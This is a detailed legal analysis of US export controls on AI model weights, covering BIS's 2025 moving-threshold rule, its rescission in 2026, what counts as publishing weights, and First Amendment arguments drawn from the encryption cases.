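In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the moving threshold had no effect. Two closed models, one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and the other with 8 × 10^26, would both have needed licenses. If another developer then published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations that became the most advanced published model, and the best published methods would need the same amount, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26. The smaller closed model would no longer need a license, but the larger one still would.

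If the developer had trained its model wastefully, however, published methods might produce an equally capable model with only 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The threshold would then be 2.5 × 10^26, and both closed models would still need licenses.

| Most advanced published model | Moving threshold | Closed model at 3 × 10^26 | Closed model at 8 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take less than 10^26 to match | No effect | Covered | Covered |
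| Trained with 4 × 10^26, and would take 4 × 10^26 to match | 4 × 10^26 | Free | Covered |
| Trained with 4 × 10^26, but would take only 2.5 × 10^26 to match | 2.5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| Trained with 9 × 10^26, and would take 9 × 10^26 to match | 9 × 10^26 | Free | Free |

A heavily trained model that performed badly would not have moved the threshold, because it would not have been the most advanced published model. It made no difference who published the model. A release by a Chinese company, or by the American company itself, could exempt an American company's closed model from the controls.

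BIS also tried to stop the threshold from falling. Training methods improve, so matching a given model might take 4 × 10^26 operations this year and half as many next year. The note therefore provided that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so a company that had lawfully exported its weights would not later need a license for the same model.

The outcome is less clear if someone uses a new method to train a better model with only 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes it. The test read by itself would then give a lower threshold, but the sentence about algorithmic improvements suggests that the threshold should stay at 4 × 10^26. BIS did not discuss this case.

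The test also did not quite match BIS's reason for it. BIS described the models it excluded from control as "less powerful" than the best open-weight model, but the note compared training operations, not capability. In the same document, BIS observed that closed developers had private techniques that gave them more capability from the same compute. A closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could therefore have been better than the published model that set the threshold at 4 × 10^26 and still not have needed a license. Conversely, a poor closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license even if anyone could download something better.

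### Who would have set the threshold

In its introduction, BIS assigned the comparison of closed models with the best open one to the US AI Safety Institute, a government office that tested AI models, and the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have long experience with supercomputers. The entry itself gave them a more limited role. An exporter could classify its own model using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the two bodies, "should such opinions have been published". Otherwise, it could ask BIS for a formal classification.

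An exporter that wanted to decide for itself therefore depended on the government to publish something first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named a web page for its guidance, but in September 2025 its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* covered chip quotas and data center rules and still had nothing on classifying model weights. Without guidance or an opinion, a company's only option under the entry was to ask BIS.

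Whoever set the number would have had to choose the benchmarks and decide how to combine them, because BIS specified neither and models often rank differently on different tests. Officials would also have had to estimate the cost of matching a model whose developer had posted the weights but kept its training methods secret. ArentFox Schiff joked about how hard it could be for a company to compare its own model with an open one.

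### Models built on published weights

Many companies train published models further. The resulting weights are new, and they are unpublished if the company keeps them private. Without a special provision, even light fine-tuning of a large published model could have produced weights that needed a license.

BIS therefore excluded models derived from published ones if the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the moving threshold, whichever was higher. The percentage gave the higher limit when the moving threshold was above 10^26 operations.

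BIS's introduction gives the fixed number in the allowance as 2 × 10^25 operations, but the regulatory text of the entry gives 2.5 × 10^25. WilmerHale describes the allowance as 10^25 operations or 10 percent. Those figures may come from the copy BIS released two days before publication, since BIS warned on its web page that the Federal Register version would control if the two differed.

The 25 percent was a share of the moving threshold, regardless of the size of the model a company started with.

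Suppose first that a company starts with a published model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, at a time when the moving threshold is below 10^26. Its allowance is 2.5 × 10^25. If it uses all of this, the total is 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the entry's basic threshold of 10^26. The allowance doesn't help this company, since it could add almost 5 × 10^25 operations without needing a license anyway.

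Suppose a company starts with a published model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, which also sets the moving threshold at 4 × 10^26. The allowance is 25 percent of that, or 10^26. The company can train the model further, to a total of 5 × 10^26 operations, and keep the result private without needing a license to export it. A competitor that trained a closed model from scratch with the same 5 × 10^26 operations would need a license.

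After this release, the company using the smaller base model would also have an allowance of 10^26 operations. It would hardly need the allowance, because any model trained with fewer than 4 × 10^26 operations in total would now be free of the controls, so the company could add almost 3.5 × 10^26.

Once the moving threshold passed 10^26, the allowance helped only developers whose base model had used more than three quarters of the threshold, because a developer who started with a smaller base and stayed within the allowance would remain below the threshold anyway. In practice, the provision let companies fine-tune the largest open models and train them up to 25 percent beyond the limit for other closed models.

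A model trained beyond the allowance lost this protection, but it was not always controlled, because its total training operations could still be below 10^26 or below the moving threshold. If the company published its new model, that model would not be controlled, whatever its size, and the wording suggests that anyone could then use it as a base and count additional operations from zero.

### Data from other models

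Publication could also change how many operations a developer had to count. Companies often train one model on text generated by another. This can make a small model much more capable, so counting only the operations in its own training would understate the compute used to produce it.

Under another BIS technical note, if training on unpublished data from a single other model accounted for more than 10 percent of a new model's operations, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the new model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too.

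For example, suppose a company has a private model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. It spends another 10^24 operations using this model to generate text, then trains a second model with 4 × 10^25 operations, half of them on that text. Neither training run reaches 10^26 alone, but the second model's count includes all three numbers. They total 1.31 × 10^26, so the second model's weights need a license.

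If the company publishes the first model's weights, it no longer has to count that model's training, and the total for the second model falls to 4.1 × 10^25. Publishing the generated text reduces the total to 4 × 10^25, even if both models stay private. In either case the second model is well below the threshold, although its training is unchanged.

BIS did not explain this difference. One possible reason is that anyone can use a published model or dataset, so keeping the second model's weights in the country would do less to stop others from building a similar one.

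### The threshold in late 2026

No official body had to set the threshold in late 2026, and public information supports only a rough estimate of it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was among the largest published models. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that it has 2.8 trillion weights, but that number alone is not enough to work out how much compute was used to train it.

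Under BIS's formula, a model the size of Kimi K3 would pass 10^26 operations after about 6 trillion training tokens if it used every weight on every token. But many large models use only a small part of their weights on each token. If the model used 50 billion weights per token, it would take about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Kimi K3's size is therefore consistent with a training run above or below BIS's threshold.

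Even an exact figure would not settle the matter, since the test concerned the cost of matching the most capable published model. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. If that gap still held in early December, the best published model was about as capable as the best closed model of early August.

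The moving threshold would then have been the number of operations needed to train an August-level model with the best public methods. If that number was above 10^26, every closed model trained with fewer operations than the moving threshold would have been exempt from the control. If public methods had become efficient enough to bring the number below 10^26, the moving threshold would have had no effect, and the basic threshold of 10^26 would have applied.

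If the control had been based on capability alone, a four-month gap would have left only the newest closed models controlled. Counting operations might have exempted some of those models too, because leading closed developers may need less compute to reach the same capability than public methods require.

### "Intentional publication" in the data center rules

The January 2025 rule also protected publication in its guidelines for data centers. Companies could apply to become "validated end users", which would let them receive large quantities of advanced chips without a license for each shipment. In return, they had to follow guidelines on security, reporting and use.

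Under the guidelines, a validated company could store 4E091 weights only in the listed countries, or in secure facilities elsewhere owned or run by companies from those countries. It also had to treat the weights of advanced models as highly confidential and control how much data left its systems. Read alone, these requirements could have stopped a company from posting its own model from one of its data centers.

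The guidelines therefore end with an exemption, which AGORA reproduces. It provides that none of the provisions "of this document" shall "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

The word "intentional" distinguishes a developer's decision to publish from a leak or theft. A company whose security failed could not defend itself by saying that its weights were now publicly available online. The exemption also covered data and code. ECCN 4E091 did not control these, but a data center's security rules might otherwise have prevented them from leaving the facility.

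"This document" most likely refers to the guidelines, because the exemption is their last sentence. The exact reference matters little, since the entry for weights had its own exclusion.

The exemption covered publishing a model's weights but did not clearly cover training the model. Under another guideline, a validated company needed BIS's permission to train a 4E091 model outside the listed countries, or to rent computers to a customer based outside those countries for training one. A model is unpublished while it is in training. Taken literally, the guideline would have required a validated company to get permission to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in Brazil, even if it had promised to publish the weights on the day it finished.

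The same guideline allowed validated companies to fine-tune a 4E091 model without permission if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original model. This limit depended on the original model, unlike the allowance for models derived from published weights.

### Non-enforcement and rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. It had received 67 comments by then, according to the rule's official record (BIS, 2025). On May 13, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

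A press release cannot by itself repeal a regulation. The Commerce Department also described its action inconsistently, saying in the web version that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

The announcement led to a dispute about Congress's role. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) before it takes effect. Congress can then use a special procedure to overturn it. Someone asked GAO whether the act applied to the May 2025 announcement.

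The Commerce Department argued that the announcement was only a first step toward a formal rescission and informed the public of how the department would use its discretion. The department relied on a test that a federal appeals court had used to decide when an agency's action is final.

GAO agreed with part of this argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (decision B-337935, May 12, 2026). It found that the planned rescission was not yet final, so Congress had no rescission to review. But it treated the promise not to enforce the rule as a separate, final decision. The promise applied to every company the rule covered, and it changed their position in practice by suspending duties such as getting a license for weights. GAO also rejected the court's test because it concerned when private parties could sue, not what Congress could review.

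GAO therefore concluded that the announcement was a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. It also confirmed that the January 2025 rule "remains legally in effect" until the department finished repealing it. A company that sent covered weights to Brazil without a license in June 2025 would have violated that rule, even though officials had orders not to enforce it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the January 2025 rule on November 19, 2026. In the new rule, which took effect the same day, BIS stated that it had never enforced the earlier one. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS removed ECCN 4E091 and several license exceptions but kept some provisions on chips.

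### The rules for weights since November 2026

Published weights are outside the EAR under the general provisions for published technology. The rescission did not change this, because the note in 4E091 had merely applied those existing provisions to weights. A developer can post a model of any size without a license or a notice to BIS.

Unpublished weights no longer have their own entry on the Commerce Control List. Those made in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but they will usually be classified as EAR99, so a company can send them to most customers in most countries without a license. It still needs a license for embargoed destinations, certain restricted parties and prohibited uses such as weapons programs. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company through an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

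The number of operations used in training no longer affects whether a company needs an export license for weights. The moving threshold and the allowance for derived models no longer exist, nor does the entry they modified. If an American company fine-tunes a published model and keeps the result private, the new weights are subject to the EAR, but the company can usually send them to a customer in Brazil without a license, however much training it has added.

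Weights from other countries no longer come under the EAR just because their developer trained them on chips subject to US controls, so the company in São Paulo can send its closed model to Buenos Aires without asking BIS. However, the November 2026 rule added a license requirement for sending advanced chips to Brazil and four other countries. BIS also tightened controls on chips for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. It exempted the recommendation systems of online stores and social media companies from that control, but its summary lists no exemption for training models that a company intends to publish.

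## What counts as publishing code and publishing weights

Encryption source code and model weights are no longer subject to the EAR once they are published. Section 734.7 defines "published" for both, but BIS set different terms for each. The table compares the encryption source code exemption when it began and today with the exclusion for weights while ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations.

| Test | Encryption source code, January 2000 | Encryption source code since March 2021 | Weights under ECCN 4E091 |
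|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | License exception; the code stays subject to the EAR | Excluded from the EAR | Excluded from the EAR |
| Notice to the government | Address or copy, by the time of export | Only for non-standard cryptography | None |
| Fees and royalties | No royalties on commercial products | Royalties allowed | No rule on royalties and no price limit |
| Compiled or derived forms | Not mentioned | Object code is free if its source code qualifies | Private fine-tuned versions are free up to a limit on added training |
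| Foreign products | No review by BXA, but no knowing exports to seven countries | The maker assesses the finished product as a new item | Foreign fine-tuned versions get the same training limit |
| Embargoed destinations | No knowing exports to seven countries, but open posting is allowed | No EAR limit on the code | No EAR limit on the weights |
| Other people's unpublished items | No effect | No effect | Can free closed models trained with less compute |

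Much of the 2000 column follows from the legal form of the permission. The general exclusion for published material still left out encryption software, according to the text in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities. BXA could therefore attach terms to its permission. For weights, BIS relied on the general exclusion and added no terms.

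The row on royalties is weak support for a legal argument that royalties disqualify weights. Section 742.15(b), in the current text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), expressly lets authors of encryption code charge royalties on commercial products, and no rule does the same for weights. But BIS wrote the sentence about encryption to undo a condition that it had imposed itself, and that condition never applied to weights.

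BIS treated private changes to weights more leniently than private changes to code. A company that privately fine-tuned published weights could export the result freely if the added training stayed within the limit, but the encryption exemption has never covered private changes to posted code.

The last row shows the biggest difference. After the programmer in Ohio posted her library, a rival with an equally strong secret program still had to send it for review. Under the weights rule, publishing a model could raise the moving threshold and so free a competitor's closed model from control.

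Since BIS deleted 4E091, few developers have needed a license for weights, whether or not they publish them. But BIS still has jurisdiction only over unpublished weights, so it would have to change its rules on published material before it could restrict published ones.

### "Without restrictions upon its further dissemination"

The current definition of "published" is newer than the encryption exemption. Until 2016, the Code of Federal Regulations defined information as published when it became "generally accessible to the interested public". BIS introduced the present wording in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), describing it as simpler but the same in scope, and as close to the wording that the United States and other countries had adopted in their joint export control arrangements.

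BIS also wrote there that the relevant restrictions "do not include copyright protections". This matters for model licenses, which usually rely on copyright.

Lawyers and commentators have disagreed about such licenses. WilmerHale wrote that the 2025 rule would exclude many open-weight models "depending on the terms of their license". *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats every open-weight model, including Meta's Llama models, as automatically published.

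Meta's license for Llama 4, a family of models it released in April 2025, is a good test case for what counts as publishing weights. It lets people "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the models. Anyone who passes them on must include a copy of the license. A separate policy forbids some uses, including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". If a company's products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users in the preceding calendar month" when Meta released the models, the company has no rights under the license until Meta chooses to grant them.

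The ban on certain uses is the easiest of these terms to reconcile with publication, because section 734.7 concerns restrictions on dissemination, and someone who may not use Llama 4 for espionage may still give copies to others. The duty to include the license shouldn't matter either. Linux's license requires people who distribute modified versions to offer their source code, yet the Linux Foundation considers source code published if it is openly available on the internet.

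The clause on very large companies is a harder case because it withholds the right to distribute as well as the right to use, so those few companies do, strictly, face a restriction on dissemination. But a textbook in a public library is published even though its author normally reserves all rights and nobody may copy it. Llama 4's license restricts copying much less.

BIS's remark about copyright fits textbooks better than model weights, for two reasons. First, it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since a training process, not a person, sets the numbers. If it doesn't, the license works only as a contract, like a confidentiality agreement, which plainly prevents publication. Second, a reader can explain a textbook to someone else without copying it, but nobody can explain 70 billion numbers, so a ban on copying weights is a ban on disseminating them.

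The 2025 rule itself provides better evidence. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a closed-weight model as one "with weights that are not published", which implies that open weights are published. For its policy on open-weight models, BIS cited a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. NTIA named Meta first among developers whose weights were "widely available", meaning users could download them. Meta's licenses already had the 700 million clause by then. BIS therefore probably meant to exclude models released on Llama's terms, although the wording of section 734.7 doesn't quite settle it.

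The text does not settle whether weights count as published if their license lets anyone download them but forbids all copying. Such weights would resemble a newspaper website, which is published, but the license would also stop the public from sharing the model.

### Accounts, approvals and region blocks

Material can count as published even if people must create an account to get it. The eCFR's first example of publishing is a subscription open to "any individual who desires to obtain or purchase" the material. Subscribers generally have to give a name and a way to pay, and library users need a card. Sending model weights to everyone who registers and accepts a license is much like these cases.

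Requiring approval is different if the developer can refuse requests. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lets a developer either approve every request automatically or review each one by hand. Automatic approval fits the subscription example. If the developer reviews requests and accepts only researchers at universities it recognizes, the weights are not available to any individual who wants them, so under the text they are fairly clearly not "published". It is less clear whether weights are published when the developer reviews requests but refuses almost nobody.

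Model weights that require approval to download can quickly become published. If the license allows redistribution, any approved user can lawfully post the weights on an open website. They then count as published because the public can get them without approval, even if the developer's own page still requires it.

Section 734.7 doesn't specify which public must have access, so it is unclear whether weights count as published if the developer blocks some regions. Suppose a developer blocks downloads from China but lets everyone else share the files freely. A person in Shanghai can get a copy from a website in Singapore, and the developer has a good argument that it has published the weights. If the license also forbids users to send copies to China, that is a restriction on dissemination in the ordinary sense of the words. Llama 4's terms are close to this. They grant no rights to individuals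 living in the European Union or companies based there, although people there may use products built on the models.

This could have produced a perverse result under 4E091. A developer that barred Chinese users out of caution might have lost the exclusion and then needed licenses to supply Brazil and India, while one that let everyone in would not have needed any.

The definition sets no minimum period for a posting. When BIS revised it in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because the website might be obscure and nothing specified how long the material had to stay up. Another warned of "intentional abuse". BIS answered only that material published as the section provides is not subject to the EAR. Under the definition's wording, a company that posts a model on an obscure page for one afternoon, for anyone to download and share, has therefore published it. The phrase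 "has been made available" suggests that taking the page down would not undo the publication.

### Weights without training code or data

Many developers publish a model's weights but not the data or programs they used to train it. ECCN 4E091 covered parameters, but its first note excluded published parameters, whether or not the training data and programs were also published. The exclusion therefore didn't depend on whether such a model counts as "open source", which people dispute.

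The unpublished training programs are a separate item and remain subject to the EAR. Likewise, a developer that publishes its training code and a detailed paper but withholds the weights has published only the code and the paper.

### Leaks

In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA models on a file-sharing network, although Meta had released them only to researchers it approved. The models were far too small to fall under the later export control on model weights, but the leak shows that weights can become public against a developer's wishes.

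The definition of "published" does not specify who must do the publishing. During the 2016 revision, somebody pointed out that it did not appear to cover information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". BIS agreed but left the definition unchanged, replying that other laws and regulations deal with such cases.

In 2015, the State Department proposed a different approach for military technical data, which it controls under separate regulations. The Export Law Blog explained that data released without authorization from one of several government offices would not have counted as public. Thirty people wrote to BIS to oppose that idea, and BIS noted that its own definition had no such provision.

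In older questions and answers, printed with the EAR in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), BIS stated that the regulations do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". This makes sense for a scientist who publishes a paper, since publishing could otherwise be an illegal export. Applied to a leak, it suggests that an employee who posted a closed model publicly might not have violated the EAR, though the employee would probably have violated trade secret law and a contract. A spy who sent the same file privately to a foreign government would have made nothing public, and would have needed a license under 4E091.

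Stealing model weights does not by itself publish them. In 2025, BIS listed "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" among those who could use a closed model, so it considered a stolen model closed as long as the thieves had not released it. A stolen model that anyone can download is harder to classify. Read literally, the definition covers it, because the weights are available to the public and the thief has imposed no restrictions. On that reading, the developer could have exported its own copy without a license, and the leak could have raised the moving threshold for everyone else.

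BIS could answer that the owner's restrictions still apply even when people ignore them. It could also point to its data center guidelines, which, in AGORA's copy, protected only the "intentional publication" of weights. But the note to 4E091 does not include the word "intentional", and a court might think BIS would have included it if it had wanted that limit. The literal reading seems stronger. It also avoids making every later copy of a file already on thousands of computers a possible violation of US law.

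### Source code or object code?

In the 2025 rule, BIS described AI models as "software programs" but placed their weights in an entry for technology. It did not say whether weights were more like source code or object code.

Model weights behave like object code when someone runs or reads them, but they are much easier to change than a compiled program. Someone who has them can train the model further, such as on a new language, with a small fraction of the original compute. BIS noted that access to weights makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Because they can be modified, weights resemble source code, which programmers publish largely so that others can change it. But a programmer can find and change one line for a known reason, while fine-tuning shifts many numbers at once and its effects are hard to predict.

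Classifying weights as object code would have mattered most for closed models, because the deemed export rule does not apply to object code. Foreign employees and visiting researchers could have worked with closed models in California without a license, and BIS would not have needed its waiver for permanent employees.

Whether published weights count as source code or object code would matter if BIS applied rules like those for encryption to them. Published encryption object code is outside the EAR only if the corresponding source code is also public. If weights were treated as object code, the nearest equivalent to source code would be the training programs and data. A developer that published only the weights would then not qualify for the exemption, and most developers of open-weight models would be in that position.

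Such a rule would make little sense, however. HP argued for freeing compiled encryption programs from export controls because anyone with the source code could compile it, usually in minutes. Someone with all of a model's training programs and data still has to train it. A training run of 10^26 operations would take one advanced chip about 8,000 years at a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and would take 10,000 such chips close to ten months. Publishing the training materials doesn't give most people the weights, so it can't be the reason for freeing them.

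The analogy with object code also raises a more basic problem for the exclusion. In its entry for encryption software, the 2025 rule repeated the functional argument of 1996. If that argument is enough to keep published encryption programs under control, it applies at least as well to published weights, since they have a great deal of functional capacity and a reader can learn very little from them. BIS did not mention this conflict, although the two entries appear four pages apart in the same rule.

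### A notice for published weights

The notice for encryption source code gave the government a record of what authors had posted and where, and either a copy or an easy way to get one. The NSA could study the code without having to find it first. Notices did not identify the people who downloaded the code, and BIS could not refuse or delay a posting.

A similar notice for weights would add little for major models, because their developers usually announce them and officials can download them like anyone else. It would be more useful for obscure models and for ones whose developers soon take them down, especially if the government kept a copy. The government could then test the model and warn, for example, hospitals or banks about a new kind of attack.

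But BIS could not have told from the weights alone whether a model exceeded the agency's threshold because, as with Kimi K3, a model's size doesn't reveal how much data its developer trained it on. A notice would also have to state at least the number of operations used in training, and BIS would mostly have to take the developer's word for that number.

Timing is the greater limit, because if developers of weights could wait until just before posting to notify the government, as encryption authors could, officials would learn of a dangerous model too late to stop people from copying it. Notice 30 days in advance would leave time for tests and for officials to ask the developer to wait, but it wouldn't let them block publication. BIS might try to use an is-informed letter during those 30 days, since the weights would still be unpublished and subject to the EAR. Such a letter could restrict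 private transfers abroad, but it probably couldn't forbid the posting itself, because BIS has never defined posting weights as an export, though it defined posting encryption software that way in 1996.

BIS would also have to decide what happens when nobody sends the notice. Under the approach used for encryption source code, the weights would remain subject to the EAR, and the burden would fall mainly on people other than the developer. If the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 ignored the requirement, and a control like 4E091 still reached foreign weights, an American company that passed the model to a customer in Brazil could need a license for a file the customer could download in an hour. A separate duty to report, with a fine for developers who don't, would avoid this, but it would be hard to enforce against a company with no business in the United States.

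## The reasons for exempting publication

BIS has never given one overall reason for exempting published programs and models from export controls. Judges, officials and commentators have offered three: the First Amendment protects publishing as speech, controls on a file that anyone can download achieve nothing, and open release may do more good than harm. These reasons support exemptions of different scope, and the first two are noticeably weaker for weights than for source code.

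### Source code in court

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in a short program, and later wrote out the program's steps in English. He asked the State Department, which then controlled encryption exports, whether he could publish. It told him he needed a license for all three, and in February 1995 he sued. The department soon conceded that the paper didn't need a license, but it still claimed control over the program and the English instructions.

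Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in Bernstein's favor. When President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, Bernstein added that department to the suit, and Patel found its new rules unconstitutional too. The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one.

The panel treated the license requirement as a "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts distrust such rules more than almost any other limit on speech. The panel looked for clear limits on officials' discretion, a short deadline and prompt review by a judge, and found none. BXA could refuse any export it considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. It had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a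 refusal in court.

These defects mattered only if source code was expression. The government argued that it was controlling the software's function, and the National Security Agency had recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of any ideas it contained. The panel replied that programmers write source code for other people to read, that a computer cannot run it until someone compiles it, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The panel also said that if any function were enough to remove protection, the government could require licenses for spoken words once computers could respond to them.

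Officials justified the control by what code does, which was an awkward argument for restricting Snuffle. The program filled fewer than four printed pages, and it could not encrypt anything even after compiling because Bernstein had left out an essential component.

The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. A majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger group, and their order withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). BXA then issued the January 2000 rule, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel without deciding it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in July 2003 Patel ruled that he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General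 First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the withdrawn opinion is influential but has no legal force.

The other case produced a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. BXA told him in July 1997 that four of his five programs fell under 5D002. He could export a textbook chapter on paper, but he would need a license to export it electronically if it contained controlled code. A district court upheld the rules, finding that source code was more functional than expressive.

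In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it did not strike down the export rules. The government could still cite what the code does to justify regulating it, but would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". The judges thought that national security could outweigh free speech in an appropriate case. They sent Junger's claims back to the district court for consideration under the January 2000 rule.

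Neither case therefore left a binding decision requiring BXA to let people post encryption code. BXA relaxed its rules while the Ninth Circuit was waiting to rehear Bernstein's case, which suggests that the litigation put pressure on the agency. BXA gave open source development as its reason for the change.

Free speech is a good reason to exempt the first posting of source code, because that is when the author speaks. It is a weaker reason for the exemption BXA wrote, which covered only public code, even though a cryptographer who emails unpublished code to a colleague in Berlin is also exchanging ideas. In October 2000, BXA also exempted free compiled programs, although the Bernstein panel had expressly declined to say whether object code was expression.

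### Are weights speech?

Most of the legal writers who have compared weights with source code think weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection. Rozenshtein argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against protection. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that courts would defer to the government on limits to weights, but accepts that some laws on AI models could still violate the First Amendment.

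Bernstein was helped by statements from cryptographers who wrote code to explain their methods to one another. Similar evidence would be hard to produce for weights, because people don't write out 70 billion numbers to communicate an idea. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, but biologists also learn from bacteria, and mailing bacteria is not usually speech.

On the other side, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a narrow rule serves a compelling purpose. The essay concedes that this is contestable. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that users have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make expressive choices when they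 select training data and decide how a model should behave.

Barthold's argument is strongest against a law that tells a developer what its model may say. A limit on sending weights abroad affects the developer's choices about content less directly. The Bernstein panel discussed an example from an earlier Supreme Court case. A law requiring a newspaper to get a building permit for its printing plant is not a prior restraint, because it gives officials little opportunity to censor. A license for weights could resemble that permit if it depended only on something like the number of operations used in training. It would look more like the system the panel rejected if officials could refuse any model whose release seemed contrary to foreign policy.

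The argument resurfaced in mid-2026, after the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's closed models. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay from that period, describes new claims that models themselves are speech and replies that governments already regulate many things that are technically speech.

If courts gave weights the same protection that source code received in *Junger*, the government might be able to defend a restriction by showing, for example, that a model makes it much easier to break into hospital computers. It would also have to show that the restriction would help, which would be difficult if hackers could download a Chinese model that was just as good.

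Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Based on the Bernstein opinion, those protections could be narrow grounds for refusing a license, a fixed deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a judge. Under the Supreme Court precedent that the panel applied, the government might also have to go to court and prove its case.

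Vagle's position seems right, mainly because wrongly omitting these protections would do much more harm than wrongly including them. If the government includes them and courts then decide that weights are not speech, it will have held some unnecessary hearings. If it omits them and courts decide that weights are speech, it could lose the whole system, perhaps while using it to hold back a dangerous model. But with the protections in place, a deadline could expire before testers understand what a model can do, and officials might have to show a judge the kind of classified evidence that Clinton's 1996 order was meant to keep out of court.

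### What futility can justify

In 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped controlling some compiled encryption programs, reasoning that this would change nothing because people could already post them freely and anyone could then download them.

Restricting copies of a file that is already online would be ineffective, which is a sound reason to exempt them. Once a programmer in Ohio has posted her encryption library, an engineer in Damascus can download it from her website or any other site that has a copy. A rule against emailing it to him would inconvenience her without keeping it from him. The same is true of a published book or set of model weights.

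Before she posts the library, however, she may have the only copy, and a license requirement could keep it from the engineer for as long as she obeyed the law. Nobody will be able to control the file after she posts it, but that is, if anything, a reason for officials to review it first rather than a reason to let her post it.

BIS did not have to face this problem in 2011, because people could already post the programs freely. Its argument assumed this freedom and so cannot justify it. The 2011 rule still required a company with a mass-market encryption program to register with BIS, and in some cases submit the program for classification, before publication could take it outside the EAR.

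Another version of the futility argument, that foreigners may already have something just as good, does apply to a first posting. That was plausible for a library built on a published algorithm, although Clinton's order had ruled out this kind of argument for encryption. For weights, it would support exempting a model that is no better than the ones people can already download, but not one that is far ahead of them. BIS made this kind of comparison for closed models when it wrote the moving threshold, but it exempted published models without one.

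The government might also be unable to enforce a rule against posting. This was a serious problem with encryption, because a student with a computer could write a program like Snuffle, and BXA could not monitor every programmer in the country. But training a model with 10^26 operations takes thousands of advanced chips and many months, so few American organizations can do it, and officials could identify most of them without much trouble.

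A US rule against posting model weights would bind American companies but would not stop foreign developers such as Moonshot AI. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026, and an article in Lawfare placed the model within one generation of the leading American ones. The foreign direct product rule of January 2025 could in principle have covered some foreign weights, but a company that publishes from Beijing has little reason to ask BIS for permission.

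Controls on published weights are a little less hopeless than controls on published encryption code, which runs on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, so just holding them in memory requires about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many users will therefore rely on a company that runs the model for them, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that the law can reach hosting sites and cloud services. Rules on these services would not stop a foreign intelligence agency with its own data center, but they might stop many petty criminals. BIS's claim that control has no effect after publication is therefore too strong for the largest models.

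### The balance of benefits and risks

In 2025, BIS excluded published weights from its export controls because it judged that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The open weight paradox*).

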